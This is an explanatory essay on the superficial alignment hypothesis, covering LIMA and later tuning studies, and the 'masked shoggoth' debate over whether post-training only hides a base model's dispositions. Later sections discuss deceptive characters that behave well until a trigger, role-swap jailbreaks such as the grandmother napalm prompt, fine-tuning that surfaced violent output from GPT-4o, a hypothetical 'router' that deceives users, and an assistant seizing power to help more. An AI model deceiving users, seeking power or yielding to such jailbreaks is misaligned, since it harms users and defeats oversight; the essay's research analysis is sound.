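# How safety researchers and open-model advocates read the superficial alignment hypothesis

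## What does the hypothesis say, and what did its authors test?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in the first and largest stage of its training, and that later stages mostly teach it how to present an answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly from Meta, proposed it in *LIMA* and trained a model of the same name to test it. Some builders of open models have since taken the hypothesis to mean that a good model needs only a little tuning. Some safety researchers hold a related view, that tuning makes a model seem friendly without changing what is underneath. Internet cartoons draw this as a "shoggoth", a monster behind a smiley-face mask.

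### From base model to assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust the weights whenever it predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

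Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both the base model Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on it, name George W. Bush. The base model then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, while Tülu 3 adds the dates of Bush's presidency and stops.

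Post-training is all the training that turns the one into the other. In 2023 it had two main parts. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next word, but only on prompts paired with the answers developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare whole answers, a second model learns from their choices to score any answer, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Lambert and colleagues gave that method its current name in late 2024, well after the hypothesis appeared.

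Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, while others keep the weights private and offer access over the internet. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, say open-weight models have unique benefits for research and customisation. They also warn that people can tamper with these models and use them without oversight, and that nobody can reverse a release.

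### Three claims in one

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model is trained on text in every format on the web (forum quarrels, news reports, lists of links) and can continue any of them. On this account, tuning selects the narrow range of text that looks like a helpful assistant answering a question. As a corollary, they propose that if alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

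The hypothesis combines three claims, that capabilities come from pretraining, that a few examples are enough for tuning, and that tuning changes little beyond the manner of answering. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, divide it in much the same way but word it more strongly. They say that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and that a few examples saturate a model's performance, where the original says only that they tune it "sufficiently". Evidence against the stronger version may therefore not refute the original.

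One claim can also be true when the other is false. A base model might have an ability that takes a hundred thousand examples to bring out, which would make the claim about origin true and the claim about data false. Or a handful of examples might change a model a great deal, which is roughly Lambert's view of LIMA. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong for today's heavily post-trained models and does not think "superficial" is the right word for what post-training does.

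In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis's terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, so supporters offer different kinds of evidence for it. Some show that a model adapts to a task from few examples. Others show that it adapts when only a few of its parameters change, or when it is given a well-designed prompt and no parameters change. Adapting from few examples bears on the claim about data, while adapting with few changed parameters bears more on the claim about depth.

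LIMA shows that format and capability can be hard to separate. Its authors began many of the example answers they wrote by acknowledging the question, and in early runs this consistent format generally improved performance. They guessed that it helps the model form a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning before the answer. If they were right, a change in format improved the substance of the model's answers.

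### The LIMA experiment

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, without RLHF. They took 750 pairs from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves. The last 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and they lightly edited some of these.

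A thousand examples is very few, but choosing them took a lot of work. LIMA used only top Stack Exchange answers that scored at least ten, ran between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and were not written in the first person. The aim was to collect varied questions with answers in a uniform style. The paper lists this effort as the method's main limitation.

The test used 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of authors. The two groups had been in contact beforehand, and the authors admit that some shared assumptions show in the data. Of the 50 test prompts they examined closely, 43 had a training example somewhat like them in format. LIMA failed 6 of those 50. It failed 4 of 20 prompts, counted separately, that had no such training example, a slightly worse rate on a very small sample.

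The paper compared LIMA with five other models. The authors made one of them, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA base model on 52,000 machine-generated examples. The others were commercial models as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. For each prompt, crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and said whether either was significantly better. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs under the same instructions. It agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, close to the 82% agreement among the crowd workers themselves, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own in 19% of cases.

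People found LIMA's answers equivalent or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to the paper's abstract. The blogger Cleo Nardo broke this figure down in *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023). LIMA won about 18% of the time, and another 25% were ties, meaning only that the judge saw no significant difference. GPT-4 won the remaining 57%.

Nardo then estimated how often LIMA would have beaten GPT-4 if the judges had not been allowed to declare ties. The estimate assumes that a judge's preference for LIMA follows a normal distribution across prompts, with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and that the judge declares a tie whenever the preference is within some distance ε of zero. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons and won or tied 43%, so Φ(μ − ε) = 0.18 and Φ(μ + ε) = 0.43, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Solving these equations gives μ ≈ −0.55, so LIMA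 would win about Φ(−0.55) ≈ 29% of forced choices. Excluding the ties gives a lower figure, 18 out of 75, or 24%.

| Rival | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | LIMA's share without ties (Nardo's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

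The row for Alpaca is the most informative because the two models share a base, so the gap between them comes from the tuning data. The model with one fifty-second of the data won twice as often as it lost, which is decent evidence that a small, careful dataset can beat a large, careless one. The commercial models differed in both base model and post-training, so a loss to GPT-4 might come from either. A defender of the hypothesis can attribute that loss to LLaMA's pretraining and a critic can attribute it to the missing RLHF, and the comparison can't settle which is right.

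Smaller experiments in the same paper also bear on the claim about data. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was trained on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, the quality of its answers did not improve. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training set raised its share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. In the Stack Exchange experiment, ChatGPT graded the answers from one to six, and its instructions reserved a six for answers that make explicit use of headings, bullet points or numbered lists. This weakens the result, because a model that had learnt only the format would score rather well.

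### Would benchmarks have been better?

Nardo's broader complaint was that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. Nardo argued that users care whether a chatbot can pass a medical exam or write code that meets the specification, and that a crowd worker's preference measures neither well. Commenters on the post disagreed. One thought human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. Another pointed out that alignment training hardly changes scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

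The second reply seems to me to be a reason for running the tests.

LIMA and Alpaca share a base model, so if capabilities come from pretraining, they should get similar benchmark scores once both can follow the answer format. Comparing those scores could have tested this prediction.

Raghavendra and colleagues later showed how far preference and accuracy can diverge. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then had GPT-4o compare their answers on a mathematics test. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's answers 84.4% of the time, though that copy got only 14.7% of the problems right, against 46.5% for the other. On questions that require several look-up steps, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model, so preference does sometimes track correctness. Because the judge was a model, these results only partly weaken the commenter's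 case for human judges. Many requests like those used to test LIMA, such as for parenting advice or a stand-up routine, also have no answer key.

### The safety check and the two meanings of "alignment"

Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that fully or partly refused them and explained why. They then tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its replies safe. Six of the ten prompts with malicious intent got safe replies. LIMA did worst when the intent was implicit. One user, fed up with a neighbour's barking dog, wanted to slip something into its food that would "look natural", and LIMA gave advice on a sedative.

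The 80% score is hard to interpret without a comparison. As Nardo objected, the authors published no such score for any of the five rivals, although the rivals had already answered the same prompts as part of the main test. The authors also had no version of LIMA trained without the thirteen refusals, so the effect of those refusals remains unknown. Nardo also noted that the authors had written most of the test prompts themselves, and a system's builders may fail to break it even when others could.

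This disagreement comes from different uses of the word "alignment". For Zhou and colleagues, aligning a model means fitting it to users' tasks and preferences, so that it answers as a helpful assistant would. Safety researchers often mean that a model will behave safely on any input. One commenter on Nardo's post illustrated the difference with the phrase "99.7% aligned". If it means that 99.7% of answers are good, about one answer in 300 is bad, which the commenter would find horrifying if a single failure could be catastrophic. If it means a 99.7% chance that the model is safe on every input it will ever receive, the commenter would gladly accept those odds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the confusion by writing that a model is "adapted" to a task, and keep "alignment" only in the hypothesis's name.

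LIMA did well for its size and cost by the helpful-assistant standard. The stricter standard concerns dispositions, meaning how a model tends to act across situations, including ones absent from its training. One answer to each of 300 mostly ordinary prompts is weak evidence of those tendencies. Nardo argued that no small set of good examples could determine which dispositions a model has, since a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger would produce the same examples. A commenter fairly replied that ruling out bad answers was never part of the hypothesis.

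The authors also did not systematically attack the model. They concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response, but they give no rate. They did not try to reverse the tuning either. Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it, and if 1,000 examples can turn a base model into an assistant, a similar number might be enough to remove its refusals.

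## Why do open-model builders read it as good news, and is a little tuning enough?

Pretraining is the expensive part of building a language model, and a company that releases an open-weight base model has already paid for it. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, and a thousand good examples can turn a base model into an assistant, a university lab or a small firm could download the weights and build a competitive assistant very cheaply. It would not need the paid raters and reward models that RLHF uses. The argument also assumes that the free base model is about as good as the ones leading companies keep private, and that a few examples are enough to bring out the abilities users want.

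### Who drew this conclusion in 2023

Zhou and colleagues came close to drawing that conclusion themselves. They wrote that LIMA's results strongly supported the hypothesis and that pretraining matters more than large-scale instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The Decoder reported in *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* that OpenAI's extensive training on human feedback might matter less than people had thought. It also treated LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 as outright wins, though that figure includes ties.

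In a review that Nardo quotes in *MetaAI*, Ulisse Mini thought it very likely that within a year people could run and tune a model as good as GPT-4 on their own machines at almost no cost. Cheap tuning alone could not make this possible, since somebody also had to release a base model as strong as GPT-4's.

Nardo saw possible good news for safety as well. If the hypothesis were true, developers could pretrain a model on the whole internet, then fine-tune it on a curated set of alignment research to get an automated alignment researcher. Nardo liked the idea but thought the LIMA results were too weak to support it.

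### An assistant from a prompt alone

If tuning only selects a style, a well-written prompt might select it too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Most of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds the open Olmo models.

They began by comparing base and tuned models token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They recorded the answers that Llama 2 Chat 7B, a tuned model, gave to 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had produced next. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. For a question about the smallest dog breed, for example, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" first. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned manner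 ("Thank", "However") or refusal ("sorry", "cannot"). Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

Lin and colleagues count this as direct support for the hypothesis, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The base model was always continuing the tuned model's text, so its own choices never affected what came next. At these rates, a 250-token answer would also contain about 20 tokens outside the base model's top three, and a single word such as "cannot" can decide whether a model helps or refuses.

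Their second experiment avoids the first problem. They wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers restate the question in a friendly way, give a numbered list where one is useful, and close with a summary. The base models wrote whole answers themselves with this prompt in front of each question. GPT-4 scored 800 ordinary answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the averages.

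| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

So a page of text did about as well as the developers' tuning, and slightly better for the two stronger base models. This is good evidence that a base model can already behave like a chat assistant. It is much weaker evidence about ability, because GPT-3.5 scored 4.75 on the same test and GPT-4 scored 4.80. A test that barely separates those two models can't show that a prompted Llama matches either of them on hard problems. Style may also have affected scores meant to measure substance. Llama 2 7B scored 3.56 for factuality with three plainly written examples and no general instructions, and 4.16 with URIAL. Either the URIAL prompt drew out more accurate answers or GPT-4 gave credit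 for presentation.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a prompted base model could reproduce a particular tuned model's answers. They reasoned that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the capacity is already in the model. Using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, they compared five answers from the prompted base model with the tuned model's answer to each open-ended question. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. On 50 questions from the LIMA dataset, the similarity reached 0.33, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from Llama 2 Chat itself. On 434 contested yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

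To get that close, though, the researchers had to put a summary of the tuned model's answer into the prompt. The base model could write the answer when given a summary, but it might not have produced the same answer without one. On the contested questions, the unprompted base model mostly answered yes or no, while the tuned model much more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues also left out coding questions, where a fluent imitation could still be wrong.

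### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Chat style was the easiest case for the hypothesis. In 2025 two teams extended the argument to competition mathematics, using the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 817 problems with detailed solutions. They compared the result with copies of the same model trained on far larger datasets.

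| Training data added | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The abstract reports a rise from 6.5% to 57.1%, but 6.5% is the NuminaMath copy's score, and the model itself started from 16.5%. Ye and colleagues concluded that "any sophisticated reasoning capability, no matter how complex, could potentially be activated" by a few examples, provided that pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the examples demonstrate good reasoning. To check the first condition, they tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10% on AIME. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining, although the two models' post-training also differed.

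In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 problems in 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The starting figure differs from LIMO's because the two teams ran the test differently. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning to keep it from finishing early. Training on their whole pool of 59,000 problems brought no substantial gain over the 1,000.

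Only 53.6% of the solutions in the *s1* training set were correct. A set with that many errors is a poor way to teach mathematics, but it can still provide examples of long reasoning with self-checking. This fits elicitation, meaning that training draws out an ability the model already has.

Both experiments started from a Qwen "Instruct" model, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and not from a base model, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the groundwork came from pretraining. The small datasets also took more work to produce than their size suggests. Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems to find their 817 and took some of the solutions from R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning on millions of samples. Muennighoff and colleagues took their solutions from Google's Gemini. A small team can skip the reinforcement learning if it can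 copy the output of a larger team that has already done it.

More data may still help. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 reasoning examples and reached 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match that.

### What more examples buy

Raghavendra and colleagues did start from base models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned them on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several look-up steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each curve. Under this law every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b). The curve never goes flat, though each further step costs twice as many examples as the last. (It must fail eventually,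 since accuracy can't pass 100%.)

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full dataset, which for mathematics was 7,500 problems. A builder who judged the answers only by their style would have stopped tuning at around 100 examples and missed the later gains in reasoning.

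The power law doesn't necessarily contradict LIMO, where 817 examples beat 100,000. It describes what happens when a builder adds more data of the same kind, whereas LIMO compared different kinds of data. A model can learn much more from one long worked solution to a contest problem than from one short answer to a school exercise. The two teams also trained different models, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger and better base models gained more from the same examples. Their results are evidence against the idea that a handful of examples of any sort is enough, but a small, very good dataset might still be enough.

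Lambert, who has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts half of the hypothesis. Lambert's *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model. It compares the process to a Formula 1 team that keeps one chassis all season and improves everything around it. When Lambert's colleagues redid the post-training of a small open model, OLMoE, and left most of the pretraining unchanged, its average test score rose from 35 to 48.

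Lambert objects to the word "superficial" because of results on harder tasks. Training on a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chatbot tests, but the gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert gives this as the reason Meta would not train its Llama chat models on the LIMA data alone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can get a base model to write out full chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

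Developers' practice fits Lambert's view better than LIMA's. An open-model builder can believe that post-training elicits abilities the model already has and still do a great deal of it. Lambert estimates that the industry norm for instruction tuning is roughly a million prompts, a thousand times the size of LIMA's dataset. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the post-training data for two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, included the training sets for standard tests of school mathematics and instruction following.

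### Drawn out or newly taught?

Whether post-training ever creates abilities is harder to establish, because a model that has an ability but can't yet show it looks the same as a model that lacks it. Lambert's evidence that post-training elicits existing abilities is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat supervised fine-tuning on millions, which would be odd if the model were learning mathematics from nothing. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is usually safer to assume that a skill came from pretraining.

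Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the question very poorly understood and cite one result on each side. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that later training can't easily add what pretraining left out. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. These results are compatible, since later training might teach some new things and fail at others. But chess puzzles and new ciphers are weak evidence of how much of an ordinary assistant's ability comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

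Reinforcement learning can create abilities in other settings. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learnt to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. They expect the elicitation view to become less accurate as developers scale up post-training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell the two apart by measuring how much a model absorbs from its training data. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a list of questions. For each answer she needs only enough bits to correct the model's prediction, so a good prediction makes the message short. After each answer both of them train their copies on it in the same way, and the predictions improve. The excess description length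 is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus what the same number of fresh answers would cost with the fully trained model:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before it trains on that answer, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new answers.

In an invented case, each answer takes 5 bits to encode before training and 1 bit afterwards. If the length drops to 1 bit after the first example, the excess is 4 bits, and the model probably needed only a hint about which ability to use. If the length falls evenly over 10,000 examples, the excess is about 20,000 bits, which looks more like teaching. But a model also learns the answer format early on, and Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that this produces a brief early signal of its own.

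Using this measure, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the ability is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. Both results strengthen the case that some abilities can be brought out with very little training, but neither shows what share of a modern assistant's abilities were brought out this way.

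### Measuring tuning by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply a similar idea to the hypothesis itself. They start with a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, and a target score δ, such as 90% correct. The complexity of the task at that score is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it must handle both English and arithmetic. If the program can use a pretrained model's weights θ without counting their length, the shortest one that reaches the target has length C(T_δ | θ). The difference between this length and that of the shortest program without the model is the information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without the model become simple with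 it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, and each program they found sets an upper limit on the complexity. Some contained a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples, and others a small set of extra weights. This puts the different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and extra weights among the longest.

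Some of the programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Without help, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Another half-kilobyte program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

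For open-model builders, this is the best evidence so far, because it starts from base models and uses tests with checkable results. It also answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, since a model can reach a good score with very little added information even if the last few points take far more, and the original hypothesis didn't extend to those last points. However, the researchers measured only the length of the finished program and left out the work of finding it, much as LIMO's count of 817 examples excludes the millions that its creators discarded.

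The comparison with post-trained models partly supports the critics. To get their best score from the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. A program that large is not a small adjustment, and the base version still reached only 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 82.8% for the post-trained version. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed 0.6 megabytes to reach its best mathematics score and about 3 megabytes for instruction following. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the scores.

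Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. The 24-point gap for SmolLM3 also fits the view that post-training added something, since nothing they tried on the base model came close to the post-trained model's score. The test data complicate both readings, because the models' developers had included the benchmarks' own training sets in post-training. The researchers acknowledge that the post-trained models may have needed little help because they had already been trained on similar questions.

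A small team can avoid the problem by starting from an open model that another developer has already post-trained, as the *LIMO* and *s1* teams did. Tuning is then cheap for most purposes, but the team depends on that developer for post-training as well as pretraining.

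## Does it follow that training only puts a mask on the base model?

If post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put into a model, the model may also contain a lot that no developer wanted. Base models learn from propaganda, scams and stories about murderous robots, among other things. The masked shoggoth depicts that worry as an alien creature with its own aims, holding up a friendly assistant as its face. The image is older than LIMA, so the hypothesis gave support to a picture that already existed.

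### Where the image came from

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called Janus published the essay "Simulators". As Lambert explains in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, the essay describes a base model as a simulator of its training text. The model generates the characters who appear in its output, and no single character is the model's identity. Janus distinguished base models from the kinds of AI that early writers on AI safety had imagined: an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions.

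The drawing followed on 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Shoggoths are monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that were bred as servants but develop minds of their own and rebel. The Twitter user TetraspaceWest drew two of them, labelled "GPT-3" and "GPT-3 + RLHF", and gave the second a small smiley-face mask. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces how the meme spread. Janus posted a version in January 2023, and in February Elon Musk posted one that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. By the end of May the New York Times had published a story about the meme. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) excerpts that story, in which an AI executive calls the shoggoth "the most important meme in A.I."

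In a passage of the Times story that O'Toole (2024) quotes in *Meme in AI*, the artist, TetraspaceWest, explains that the creature thinks in a way humans don't understand, which need not make it evil or sentient. O'Toole goes further and gives the creature hidden motives, describing it as indifferent to human needs and the mask as its way of pretending to care.

The blogger Scott Alexander offered a third reading in January 2023, when he used the drawing to explain Janus's essay on Astral Codex Ten. In his account, RLHF trains a simulator not to play bad characters, until it plays only the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On this reading, the danger lies in the character itself, because an assistant devoted to helping might seize power so it could help more, even when people would rather be left alone.

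### The missing step

Nardo connected the image's background to LIMA, writing in *MetaAI* that the hypothesis, if true, would support many of the intuitions in Janus's essays. Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio arrived at the mask idea differently. In a Wall Street Journal article of June 2025, excerpted in MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025), they wrote that twenty minutes and $10 of credits on OpenAI's developer platform had exposed disturbing tendencies that "lie beneath" GPT-4o's safety training. The model had talked of killing ethnic groups and putting backdoors into White House computers. Al-Sibai, in *This Machine Hates*, likewise described the two as summoning shoggoths from within the model. But by writing "beneath", Berg and Rosenblatt assume the disputed point, that the tendencies were there before anyone went looking.

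The argument from the hypothesis to the mask is roughly that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, so post-training changes little except how the model answers. On this argument, the assistant still has all the base model's dispositions, hidden by a more polite manner.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Zhou and colleagues made a claim about knowledge, capabilities and formats, not about dispositions. A model could keep every ability it learnt in pretraining while its disposition to use some of them changed a great deal, just as a reformed burglar can still pick locks. The argument also assumes that a base model has one set of dispositions for the mask to hide, which Janus denied.

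*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, makes a similar distinction. It finds evidence that some post-training alters refusals more readily than broader knowledge and reasoning, but says this does not establish that post-training affects only style. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea of a mask entirely. It argues that fine-tuning and RLHF update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and so produce a different policy, meaning a different overall way of responding. I would not put much weight on shared parameters alone, since a small change to them could still leave most behaviour as it was. The paper's distinction between trained behaviour and external filters is more useful. A filter that blocks answers after the model has written them can be removed, and people who have seen this done may wrongly assume that RLHF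 can be removed the same way.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) provides the best support for the mask view at this stage. The paper isolated the part of alignment that consists mainly of stylistic patterns and found that adding only that part to a base model eliminated the safety and toxicity risks in its tests. Safe behaviour may therefore be among the shallower things that post-training teaches, even if other things go deeper.

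### Harmful characters who behave well

Others infer from the superficial alignment hypothesis that training only puts a mask on a monster, but Nardo saw in it an easy way to make AI safe. If the hypothesis is true, developers could build an automated alignment researcher. They could also make a safe oracle by fine-tuning a model on a curated set of safe and competent answers.

But Nardo also thought the hypothesis was probably false. In Nardo's account, a base model assigns probabilities to the kinds of writer who might be producing the text, and updates them with each word. Some of these writers are harmful, because harmful people wrote part of the internet. Fine-tuning on good answers makes openly harmful writers less likely, but it can't rule out a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears.

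Nardo made the argument in words, and Bayes' rule makes it exact. Let H be an honest helper and D a deceiver:

P(D | examples) / P(H | examples) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(examples | D) / P(examples | H)]

If the deceiver would write every example just as the helper would, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay where pretraining left them. If the deceiver slips up once in a thousand answers, a clean set of 1,000 examples multiplies the odds by 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is not much protection. If it slips up once in a hundred answers, the factor is about 0.00004.

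Nardo's argument depends on how common careful deceivers are before fine-tuning, and Nardo assumed that harmful characters start with a high probability. It also depends on fine-tuning working like an update on evidence, a view that Marks and colleagues discuss and find somewhat too strong for the experimental results. Nardo allowed that RLHF, and a related method that trains a model against written principles, could in theory escape the problem because they stop the model from being a pure predictor. RLHF had also worked better on GPT-4 than Nardo expected. So the argument is about tuning on a few good examples, and it leaves open whether heavier post-training can change a model's dispositions.

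### Is anyone behind the mask?

In March 2023, Robert_AIZI asked in the LessWrong post *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* what evidence there was that a language model has a true identity. Robert_AIZI compared looking for one to playing a shell game after the scammer has palmed the ball. A model can play a friendly assistant or a shoggoth, and Robert_AIZI saw no reason to consider either role more real. The post's alternative was to see the model as a giant pile of masks, some good and some bad.

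The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute anything, so something underneath must be doing the acting. Gwern preferred to picture the model as an actor who tries to work out who is speaking and imitates that one speaker. This would explain why many jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, work by swapping one character for another. A model asked to be a grandmother telling a bedtime story about napalm tends to stop playing the assistant, because almost no training text shows an AI assistant pretending to be a grandmother.

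Gwern is surely right that something does the computing, but it need not have goals. Robert_AIZI gave the example of physics, which is complicated enough to produce human beings but has no goals. Another commenter noticed that people in the thread meant different things by "goal". Some meant only an effect that a model's behaviour reliably has, such as predicting the next word, while others meant a target that the model represents internally and uses to guide its behaviour. The shoggoth is frightening only if it has goals of the second kind, and nobody in the exchange produced evidence that it does.

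Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave these ideas a more systematic form in February 2026. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what an AI assistant will do, one should therefore ask what kind of character the Assistant is. They leave open whether that character fully explains the AI's behavior and set out a range of views.

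Views differ on how much agency the language model has apart from the characters it plays. The "masked shoggoth" view, at one extreme, holds that the model has its own agency, plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons, and could stop in an extreme situation. The opposite view holds that the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. The "router" view is in between. It holds that post-training might build a simple mechanism for choosing which character appears, and that these choices could serve a goal none of the characters has.

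Their example of a router involves two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

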